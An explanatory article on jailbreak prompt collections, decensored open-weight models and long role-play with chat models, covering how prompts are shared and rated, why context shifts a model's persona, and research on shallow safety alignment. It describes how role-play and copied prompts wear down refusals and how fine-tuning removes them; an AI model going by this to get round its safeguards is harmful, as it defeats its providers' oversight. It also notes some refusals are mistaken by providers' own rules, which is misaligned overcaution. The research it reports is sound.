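# Jailbreak Prompt Collections, Decensored Models and Sustained Role-Play with Chat Models

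## What are jailbreak prompts, decensored models and sustained role-play?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer as an assistant in conversation, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Many people use chat models to write fiction. One way to do this is sustained role-play, in which the user writes one character's words and actions, the model writes another's, and the story develops over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, or turns. This works only as long as the model stays in character. Jailbreak prompts and decensored models are two ways to keep the model in character when its safety training would interrupt. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a model give answers it would otherwise refuse. A decensored (or "uncensored") model is one that someone has altered so that it rarely or never refuses.

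A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request or breaks off a story on safety grounds. Suppose a user is writing a dark thriller, with the user playing a detective and the model playing a kidnapper. After forty turns without a problem, the detective finds the cellar and demands to know what happened there. The model drops the kidnapper's voice, apologises, explains that it can't continue the scene and offers to take the story somewhere else, even though a published crime novel could contain the same scene without trouble.

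### Where the refusal comes from

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. At this stage, it has no particular tendency to refuse. It continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given the opening of a thriller, it will most likely write more of the story.

The habit comes from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests. In one common method, people compare replies, a second model learns to score replies as those people would, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards replies with high scores. Companies write down the behaviour they are aiming for, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec* (2025), which it calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company explains there that a language model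 can continue any text, but that it has trained its own models further on conversations in which the model plays a single participant, the assistant. In the thriller, the model was therefore playing an assistant who was playing the kidnapper, and when the cellar scene broke off, the user got the assistant's reply instead of the kidnapper's.

A chat model may also run alongside a classifier, a separate model that checks prompts or replies and blocks or flags those it rates as harmful. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says in its *Usage Policy* that real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule. It can be hard for users to tell whether the chat model declined or a classifier blocked the prompt or reply. The difference matters because changing the chat model doesn't change a separate classifier.

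### What the model reads

Before each reply, the model reads its context, which consists of the operator's instructions, any description of a character, and the conversation so far. The operator is the company or person who builds a product on the model. Its instructions, which users often can't see, can determine whether the model writes the cellar scene. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude lets operators turn on depictions of violence for fiction writing, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy and nothing suggests that the user is a minor. The same model could therefore write the scene on a site for crime writers and refuse it in a homework app.

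Role-players usually fill part of the context with a character card, a shareable file or profile that describes a fictional character and its opening scene. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how people create characters on Character.AI, a platform with more than 20 million active users. The creator must supply a name and a greeting and may add a tagline, a description and a longer definition, and the platform feeds these entries to a language model. The greeting sets the scene for both the model and the person, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). Some cards are much more detailed, such as the 300 in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of how to evaluate role-play, which have fields for personality, manner of speaking, likes and dislikes, the current scene and sample dialogue.

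A character card describes how its creator wants a character to behave, which may not be how the character actually behaves, as Kieserman and colleagues note about their own data. Most of a card is ordinary characterisation that has nothing to do with refusals. But a jailbreak prompt reaches the model in the same way, as text in the context, so a single file can hold both.

### Changing the text or changing the model

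A jailbreak prompt changes the model's input but not the model itself, so the usual refusals return in a new conversation without the prompt. A decensored model has itself been changed, so it needs no special prompt to avoid those refusals.

The second route requires access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through its provider's service, and the provider can change it, filter it and monitor its use. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. Developers fine-tune their own models during post-training, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them further, whether to improve a model's German or to make it refuse less.

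Such models used to be too large for home computers, but compression has done much to solve that. The usual form, quantization, stores each weight with less precision. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires specialist equipment, and about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a good gaming computer can handle. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered open-weight models, compression can reduce accuracy somewhat but generally leaves a model good enough for most practical purposes. Many such models are available, and the survey drew on 8,608 repositories found by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay".

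The survey makes the same distinction between the two routes, and adds that jailbreaks take expertise to write and that providers may patch them. But someone who copies a jailbreak prompt from a prompt collection (a public list, forum thread or site where people share, rate and revise such prompts) needs hardly any expertise. Much the same is true of decensored models, since one person alters the model and everyone else downloads the result.

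| | Jailbreak prompt with a hosted model | Decensored model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Someone writes the prompt; each user brings it into the conversation | Someone alters the weights and publishes them; each user downloads a copy |
| Skill the user needs | Copying text, and finding another prompt when one fails | Installing a program and picking a model that fits the machine |
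| Hardware the user needs | Anything that can reach the service | A computer with enough memory, preferably with a strong graphics chip |
| Who can see the use | The provider | Normally only the user; the hosting site may count the download |
| Who can undo it | The provider, by retraining the model, adding a classifier or closing the account | Nobody, once the user has a copy; the hosting site can only stop further downloads |

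People mix these cases. A jailbreak prompt also works on an unaltered open-weight model run at home, where no provider monitors the conversation. A company can run a decensored model on its own servers and sell access to it, and can then read the conversations.

Refusals still have value as a barrier, meaning the skill, time, money and risk of detection involved in getting past them. The two routes lower different parts of this barrier. A copied prompt needs almost no skill and no new equipment, but the user may spend an evening on prompts that no longer work and still risks detection. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its permission, monitors for violations and may suspend or close an account. With a decensored model, the risk of detection nearly vanishes, but the user has to set the model up and may need to buy a new graphics card. Someone who already owns a suitable card faces very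 little barrier.

### Why a whole story is harder to get than one answer

Researchers who test jailbreak prompts usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge decides produced content the model should have refused. This measure suits someone who wants a single forbidden answer, because they can keep trying until one attempt works. It is less suited to sustained role-play, where one failure in the middle can spoil a long run of successes.

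If a model stays in character on 99 turns out of 100, and each turn is independent of the others, its chance of getting through 50 turns without a break is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The chance falls to 37% for 100 turns and 13% for 200. Real turns are not independent, since breaks presumably cluster in the darkest scenes, and a user can often regenerate a bad reply and carry on. The figures are therefore only illustrative, but they show why a prompt with an excellent attack success rate may still work poorly for a long story.

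A ChatGPT conversation can also grow too long for the model to process whole. OpenAI then truncates it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was cut. If the jailbreak prompt or the text that set up the character was cut, the model continues the story without it.

A model can also break from a role-play without refusing outright. One of OpenAI's worked examples is a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The recommended reply declines the explicit part and supplies a non-graphic version. That's a reasonable compromise for a single request, but it can be more awkward in role-play, where the story continues with one of its characters quietly changed.

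Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey of role-playing with language models, that people mainly expect a role-playing model to be consistent with its character, whereas they expect an ordinary assistant to be helpful. These goals are usually compatible, but they conflict when the character is the user's enemy, because the more helpful the model is, the worse it plays the part.

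In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect. They took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and told a range of leading models to play them as an expert actor would. Another language model marked each inconsistency with the character, and a formula turned the marks into a fidelity score that started at 5. Averaged over the models, moral paragons scored 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The models had particular trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often showed plain aggression when the part called for cunning.

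Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and the pattern fits, since training that rewards honesty and helpfulness would interfere with playing a liar more than with playing a well-meaning brute. But their main comparison is between kinds of character rather than between the same model before and after post-training, and villains may simply be harder to write. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the portrayals from which the test set was drawn, so if models learn from similar stories, they have had fewer villains to imitate. The results are also limited to models from 2025. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a thriller can go wrong without any refusal. The kidnapper may keep talking but stop being frightening, and it's not obvious that removing refusals would fix that.

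### Allowed, barred and unlawful fiction

How much it matters that someone gets past a refusal depends largely on what the refusal was meant to prevent. Providers' own rules allow much dark fiction. OpenAI permits even erotica and extreme gore in artistic and other appropriate contexts, and Anthropic lets operators turn on violence for fiction. The cellar scene may well be allowed too, in which case the refusal was a mistake by the provider's own standard. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully match its document. A user who responds to a mistaken refusal with a jailbreak prompt is using a method that the provider may forbid to get a scene that it allows.

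Other fiction is lawful, at least in many countries, but barred by some providers. The main example is explicit sex between adult characters. Anthropic bans depictions of sex acts and erotic chats altogether. OpenAI's restrictions are less absolute, and the company has talked of an adult mode for ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article from September, reports that the mode has been postponed repeatedly and has no launch date, and that the limits on erotic content are still in place. Each company chooses its own limits, so a novelist can avoid one provider's restrictions by switching to another service.

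A fictional setting doesn't make all content acceptable, though. If the kidnapper in the thriller recites working instructions for a bomb, a reader can follow them as well as if they had come from a manual. OpenAI therefore bars detailed, actionable instructions for serious harm regardless of context, so the scene can include a bomb but not instructions for making one.

Some material is unlawful in itself, above all sexual content involving minors. Countries differ on how far their laws cover purely written, invented material, but OpenAI prohibits such content whether it is fictional or real, and Anthropic's ban expressly covers fictional settings and role-play. Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material it detects, including AI-generated material, to the authorities. The same laws apply when someone runs a decensored model on a home computer, but there is no provider to detect or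 report anything.

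## How are jailbreak prompts collected and passed on?

People share jailbreak prompts on forums, chat servers and websites. The most detailed study of this exchange is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts among 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The findings are dated, since the models have changed and some of the sources have closed, but there seems to be no later study of the same scope.

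### Building the dataset

The researchers used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on Discord (a chat service whose groups people join by invitation), three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. Reddit and Discord supplied nearly 170,000 posts, but most were news, questions or feedback.

The researchers found jailbreak prompts mainly through the labels that users had given their own posts. On most forums and servers, they selected posts tagged for jailbreaks or for bypassing restrictions, but they selected every post in a forum devoted to jailbreaking. A program then searched the selected posts for the standard layouts in which people post prompts, and two researchers checked what it extracted. On the websites, the researchers accepted the site's own tag, searched for the word "jailbreak", or took everything if the site collected only jailbreak prompts.

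| Kind of source | Number of sources | Prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Jailbreak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 3 | 1,055 | 425 | 40% |
| Discord servers | 6 | 1,106 | 469 | 42% |
| Prompt websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 | 4% |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 | 9% |

The shares of jailbreak prompts mostly reflect how the researchers searched. On the largest ChatGPT forum, for instance, they collected only posts with a jailbreak tag, so every prompt they collected there is a jailbreak prompt. The overall 9% therefore does not estimate how common jailbreak prompts were among all the prompts people shared.

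As a check, three people independently labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement was 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers therefore largely agreed on what counts as a jailbreak prompt, though the score doesn't measure how often the users' tags matched their judgment.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found the labels less satisfactory for training a classifier to detect general-purpose jailbreak prompts, which can be combined with any request. The released data had more entries than the 1,405 in the original paper. Of 2,674 distinct entries labelled as jailbreak prompts, the team kept about 900. They excluded 1,036 long role-play scenes, which were written to draw explicit material from a model with weak safety training and had no other use. Many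 of the other excluded entries also served only one purpose, or were harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts or notes for users.

Nearly two-fifths of the entries that people had shared as jailbreak prompts were the beginnings of stories. The two teams were asking different questions. Role-play scenes are noise to someone building a detector, but they may be the most relevant part of the data for anyone interested in sustained role-play.

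### Sorting the prompts into families

Many of the 1,405 prompts were revised copies of one another. To see which belonged together, Shen and colleagues calculated a similarity score for each of the 986,310 possible pairs, based on the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "Cellar" becomes "collar" with one substitution, so their distance is 1. Longer texts can differ by more characters, so a common similarity score divides the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. "Cellar" and "collar" would score about 0.83.

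The researchers then built a network of the prompts by linking any two whose similarity was above 0.5. Only 0.457% of pairs met this threshold, which gave about 4,500 links.

They then used a standard method, the Louvain algorithm, to find groups of prompts with many links inside each group and few between groups. The algorithm tries to maximise a quantity called modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (k/2m)² ]

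The sum runs over all the groups. m is the total weight of the links in the network (links between more similar prompts weigh more), L is the weight of the links inside a group, and k is the total weight of each member's links, added up over the group. The first term is the share of link weight that lies inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the links were random. The algorithm starts with every prompt in its own group and moves prompts into neighbouring groups whenever that raises Q. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process until no move raises Q.

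The result was 131 groups of similar texts, which Shen and colleagues call communities. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140 groups, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. The threshold of 0.5 was more of a judgement call, and a higher one would have split some groups. The method also compares spelling rather than meaning, so it would probably put a translation or thorough rewrite in a different group from the original, which makes it safer to read 131 as a count of wordings than of ideas.

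About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger families spread because their prompts worked. That's plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because a family with more prompts will almost inevitably have more contributors and last longer.

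The researchers also read the most central prompt in each large family to see how the family worked. Most of these prompts gave the model a new character to play or a new set of rules to follow, and the more elaborate ones combined several such techniques.

### From forums to websites

In early 2023, a new family of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The oldest and most widespread family appeared in one Reddit forum on 8 January, and variants appeared in other forums and on Discord about a month later. Some families spread slowly because their users wanted to keep them private. One took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

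Until August 2023, at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord, and in some months all of them did. From September, more than 75% came from websites. According to Shen and colleagues, users had started to package a prompt with a model, publish the pair on a website as a kind of service, and promote it on the forums. A visitor can open the page and start talking without copying and pasting a prompt.

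A single website accounts for much of the shift. It supplied 405 of the 509 jailbreak prompts from websites and all 1,036 of the role-play scenes that Piet and colleagues set aside. The two newest of the 11 large families appeared only there. One set up explicit and violent role-play, and the other had the model answer in the form of a narrative. Judging by its keywords and dates, the narrative family came from 24 accounts between 28 May and 18 December 2023, and its prompts averaged 1,050 tokens. As sharing moved to websites, ready-made scenes therefore probably also made up more of what people shared, and general-purpose prompts less.

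Jailbreak prompts across the whole collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. Writers may have been adding text to overcome new resistance in those models, but it isn't clear that this helped. In tests of 55 prompts from the large families, the correlation between length and attack success rate was only 0.156, which could easily be due to chance. Length matters little to someone who copies a prompt, since a long one is as easy to paste as a short one.

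### A few writers and many copiers

Of the 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts of any kind, 803 uploaded at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days, averaging about nine each. If those were mostly different prompts, 3.5% of the contributors supplied about 18% of the collection. The most active account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, revising them and quickly adapting them to newer models.

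Contributors were a small minority of the audience. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and the prompts they extracted came from 183 accounts, or 1.4% of the membership. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the extraction program would have missed prompts in unusual layouts. Some silent members don't copy prompts either, since they join such forums just to read. People who copy prompts also do some of the testing, as the comments under a shared prompt were often about whether it worked.

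Demand extends well beyond the people who write jailbreak prompts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter said they had tried to get an answer the chatbot had first refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. The definition was broad enough to include someone who simply reworded a refused question, so the survey doesn't measure how many people had ever used a shared prompt.

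Logged conversations give a much lower figure, but it is a share of prompts rather than of people. Piet and colleagues examined about 19,700 prompts sent to a publicly available chatbot in 2023 and found 54 jailbreak prompts, or roughly 0.3%. They inspected only prompts that led a test model to produce toxic text, so they will have missed some. The two results are compatible because a person who has tried a jailbreak once may also have sent hundreds of ordinary prompts.

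In a larger analysis of logs, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations and compared jailbreak attempts with normal chats on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. Nearly all the differences were negligible. They conclude that ordinary users' jailbreaks are limited to the complexity of everyday conversation, and they leave open whether experts could develop more sophisticated ones that laypeople could copy.

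That is consistent with a division of labour between writers and copiers, but far from proof of one. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic scorer rated the user's messages as toxic, so their count could include crude jokes and might miss polite prompts copied from a collection. Nobody appears to have directly measured what share of jailbreak attempts use somebody else's text. The best evidence for the division is still the uneven pattern of contributions.

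### What ratings and tags save, and where they mislead

If one prompt in ten works, a newcomer choosing at random from a collection would need ten attempts on average to find a working one. If a good rating system raised the chance to one in two, they would need two. Tags narrow the search further. The largest website required uploaders to state which model a prompt was for, and about 90% chose GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Once someone has found a working general-purpose prompt, they can reuse it with any number of requests, so they get in a few minutes what took the writer months of trial and error.

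Piet and colleagues reconstructed the voting on one website from 188 archived copies made between February and December 2023. People submitted prompts, which were briefly vetted, and registered users could vote each one up or down and change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. After filtering, the researchers had the vote histories of 76 prompts.

They used these histories to simulate which prompts people might choose. In their model, a novice's chance of picking a prompt is proportional to its net votes, while an experienced user's chance is proportional to how fast those votes are rising. If an old prompt has 1,000 votes and gains one a day, and a new one has 100 and gains nine a day, the novice would choose the old prompt 91% of the time and the experienced user would choose the new one 90% of the time. They assumed this behaviour rather than observing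 it, but the model shows why two people reading the same list could get very different results.

Vote totals can mislead because they combine votes from different months, and so from different versions of the model. When a prompt stops working, its old votes remain unless users come back to change them, and many presumably never do. Prompts at the top of the list also get more visitors, which gives them more chances to collect votes. Shen and colleagues report that this website stopped updating after May 2023, yet archived copies with vote counts continue until late December. A visitor that autumn could have mistaken a prompt that was popular in the spring for a current recommendation.

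A test by Shen and colleagues gives some idea of whether popular prompts work better, although it compared prompts by the size of their family, not by votes. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 large families had an average attack success rate of 69%, against 64% for a sample from the smaller ones. In the large families, 27% of the prompts tested succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% in the smaller families. On the November version, the averages fell to 10% for the large families and 16% for the smaller ones. One possible reason is that the most widely copied prompts are also the easiest for a provider to find and train against.

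A high rating is even less informative for sustained role-play, because someone may vote for a prompt after a single rude joke, and that vote counts as much as one cast after a 100-turn horror story. Tags are also an unreliable guide. Only about a third of the labelled entries that Piet and colleagues examined were general-purpose jailbreak prompts, so a newcomer who filtered by tag would still have had to sort through many other entries.

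### Sharing since 2023

More recent measurements are few and indirect. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques peaked at 3.8% of the total in March 2023 and had fallen to 0.4% in November 2025. But complaints about censorship and content policy barely changed over roughly the same period, from 5.9% in January 2023 to 5.4%.

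People had not necessarily stopped sharing prompts. Dai and colleagues point out that users post about what they find worth posting about, and that discussion of particular uses may have moved to specialised forums. The forum devoted to jailbreaking, which had about 13,500 members in 2023, had grown to more than 229,000 by the time Reddit closed it on 18 December 2025, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025). If the figure is right, membership had grown about seventeenfold while the subject was fading from the general forum. Membership doesn't measure activity, however, and there seems to be no published research on where those users went.

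Character platforms have made it normal to use text that somebody else wrote. Character.AI had 18 million characters by 2025, and according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI*, people there interact almost exclusively through characters that others have created. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes users adapting and remixing one another's characters. Someone who loads another person's character card or preset (a saved set of instructions that a role-play program adds to every conversation) may unknowingly load a jailbreak prompt with it, although sharing and remixing characters is not in itself jailbreaking.

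There appear to be no published counts of jailbreak text in character cards or presets, so it's unclear how common it is. A count could draw on the 5,761,412 pieces of text that Kieserman and colleagues collected, which users had written to define characters on Character.AI. The researchers closely analysed 2,468 of these, but they were studying what kinds of characters people make and why.

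## Why does the start of a conversation change what a model will write later?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far, and the program that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as

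P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in the context, wₙ₊₁ is the next token and the vertical bar means "given". The program then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process, so the model's own words become part of the text it continues.

By the time the detective in the thriller reaches the cellar, the context contains forty turns of story. The model wrote the kidnapper's lines, but they influence its next prediction just as the user's lines do. In most stories, a character who has been menacing for forty turns stays menacing, so post-training has to overcome the model's tendency to continue the scene.

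### How a character takes shape

Shanahan and colleagues describe every conversation with a chat model as a kind of role-play. A simple dialogue system begins with a short preamble that describes a helpful assistant, often followed by sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever someone fitting that description would say. But the conversation soon supplies far more information about the speaker than the preamble did, so the original description "will be extended and/or overwritten."

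They compare this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, but a model can give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without having picked anything. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

A fictional character can develop in the same way. After the thriller's opening scene, the kidnapper might still turn out to be a grieving father or a hired thug, and each new line rules out some possibilities. The opening has a lot of influence partly because it rules out many at once. A character card that describes a cold, patient man with a grudge makes the hired thug unlikely, and everything the model writes afterwards has to fit both the card and the scene.

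This account concerns models before post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends it to finished chat models. The paper argues that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of its evidence is that networks represent the Assistant with many of the same internal patterns they use for people and characters in ordinary text.

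Some behaviour is hard to reconcile with this view. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, a Claude model answered no and then yes in the same reply, which no normal character would do. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, but say they are unsure how complete this explanation is. It's probably best to treat their account as a useful approximation.

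### Earlier text as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this idea. Its starting point is that documents tend to be coherent, so a biography usually remains a biography from one sentence to the next. To predict a document well, a model has to work out from the early sentences what kind of document it is. In the paper's example, the language model GPT-3 is given text stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie. It gives the highest probability to "Polish", even though nobody has told it to name nationalities.

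In simplified form, their formula is

P(next text | context) = Σ P(next text | kind of text, context) × P(kind of text | context)

The sum covers all the kinds of text the context might belong to. In effect, the model makes a prediction for each kind and gives more weight to the kinds that fit the context better. Xie and colleagues proved that this process finds the right kind of text, given enough examples, but only for artificial documents much simpler in structure than real language.

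The weights change according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The new odds of one kind of text over another equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new evidence's probability in the first kind to its probability in the second.

As an invented example, suppose a conversation must be either the words of a safety-trained assistant or a story by a narrator who never refuses. Post-training has set the starting odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant. The narrator is twice as likely as the assistant to write each in-character turn, so each one doubles the narrator's odds.

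| In-character turns | Odds, narrator to assistant | Probability of narrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 to 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 to 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% |

After seven turns, the narrator is the more likely of the two. Every turn, including the seventh, doubles the odds, but someone watching only the model's replies might see little change for several turns and then a rapid change.

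An opening text can have the same effect as several turns. If a character card is 16 times as likely to introduce a narrator's story as an assistant's conversation, the odds of a story are 16 to 99 before the first turn, and three in-character turns raise them to 128 to 99. The same reasoning applies to jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character.

In this arithmetic, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, so a doubling on the first turn counts the same as a doubling on the seventh. The start of a conversation is still special because it affects what the model writes next. An opening that makes an in-character reply more likely will usually produce one, and that reply makes the next one more likely too. An opening that draws out the assistant's voice has the opposite effect.

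### Where the example is too simple

The example's most important omission is a third possibility, an assistant that will play a kidnapper but won't write certain content. Until the story reaches that content, this assistant would write the same lines as the unrestricted narrator. Forty turns of ordinary villainy are therefore no evidence for one over the other, and their relative odds remain what they were after post-training. That may be why the model in the thriller doesn't refuse until the story reaches the cellar.

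The example also assumes that every turn is equally strong evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a formula in which each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples in the context, γ is the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly its effect tails off. When α is 0, the formula gives the steady doubling in the invented example. If α were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of N, and seven doublings would take 49 turns instead of seven.

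To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave small open-weight models yes-or-no questions about personality and measured how their answers changed as the context included more answers typical of a particular character. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that the researchers had held back. That's a very close fit, but the largest model had only 9 billion weights, and a yes-or-no question is far simpler than a scene in a novel. The formula also describes averages over many contexts, so it can't predict when a model's behaviour will change in a particular story.

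If the Bayesian picture is right, post-training might change only the starting odds and leave the model's knowledge of other kinds of text intact. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) by comparing Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The training made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough contrary context could still bring it back.

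Arora and colleagues also trained small models on artificial data, which let them control everything the models learned. A modest amount of further training on chosen examples mostly changed the starting odds. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also changed what the models had learned about each kind of text, so post-training can do more than shift the odds. Other curves, not based on Bayesian reasoning, fitted the results about as well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

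### Why post-training can give way

One common explanation is that the aims of post-training can conflict. A chat model learns to follow instructions, stay in character when asked, and refuse some content. It can do all three in most stories, but in the cellar scene it can't both stay in character and refuse. Its reply depends on how strongly training has established each habit in similar situations.

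Developers try to settle some conflicts in advance by training models to give different weight to instructions from different sources, such as the operator and the user. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) notes that this weighting is unreliable for some conflicts. That supports the explanation only indirectly, since a conflict between two instructions differs from a conflict between an instruction and a refusal. The explanation is also hard to test, because one can describe almost any failure afterwards as one aim overriding another.

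Another possibility is that the training examples are too short. If nearly all the refusals in post-training come in the first turn or two, the model has had little training in refusing after forty turns of fiction. This is plausible, but the companies behind the leading hosted models generally don't publish the length of their training conversations, so outsiders can't easily check.

There is better evidence for a third explanation, that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the versions that existed before post-training. They gave both versions of a model the same request and the same partial reply, and compared the probabilities that each version assigned to the next token. Their measure of the difference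 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_after(token) × ln [ P_after(token) / P_before(token) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero when the two versions make identical predictions, and it becomes large when post-training has made a previously unlikely token likely.

For example, suppose the earlier version would open its reply with an apology 10% of the time, and the later version would do so 95% of the time. If everything other than an apology counts as a single alternative, then

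D = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.0

Now suppose that, twenty tokens into the reply, the earlier version gives the next word a 50% chance and the later version gives it 52%. D is then less than 0.001. In this invented case, post-training has greatly changed how the reply begins but barely changed how it continues.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real models. They used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and calculated the divergence at every position in the answer. It was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones, which they call shallow safety alignment.

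They also looked at how far a refusal's opening words determine the rest of the reply. The post-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal to the version without post-training, its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. That version had never been trained to refuse, but its training data included plenty of text in which a refusal, once begun, continues. Marks and colleagues would likewise expect a reply that begins by complying to go on complying.

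Training could produce this pattern. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can therefore make a harmful reply very unlikely by making its opening very unlikely, without needing to change how the model continues after that opening. People who write example replies rarely start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. When a model instead learns from scores on its own replies, nearly all its replies to such requests soon begin with a refusal, so the scores provide almost no information about how to continue after a harmful opening.

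If refusal works this way, long role-play weakens it at the start of each reply, where it is most vulnerable. Every earlier reply in the thriller has opened with the kidnapper's voice or a description of the house, which makes another such opening more likely. But each turn also gives the model another chance to open with a refusal, which might be why the scene breaks off between turns and not in the middle of a threat. This is an inference, since Qi and colleagues tested answers to single requests and not stories.

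Further training can change this pattern. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further on 256 harmful requests, using some examples in which a reply started badly and then returned to a refusal. This considerably raised the divergence in later tokens, with only a small loss of general usefulness. In a standard test comparing each version against an older model, judges preferred the original Llama's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained version's 49.5% of the time.

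More recent methods go further. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for models that reason in writing before they answer. It reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reply on safety questions and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before replying, so that refusal depends on this assessment rather than on a stock opening phrase. It's unclear how shallow today's leading hosted models are. *ShallowDefend* describes current models in general as shallow, but relies on the 2024 paper for that claim.

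### Drift in long conversations

A character that the user set up can also fade, leaving the ordinary assistant in its place. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models gradually lost an assigned role or stopped following their original instructions. In one, from 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), that experiment used an older open-weight model, Llama 2 70B, in conversation with itself.

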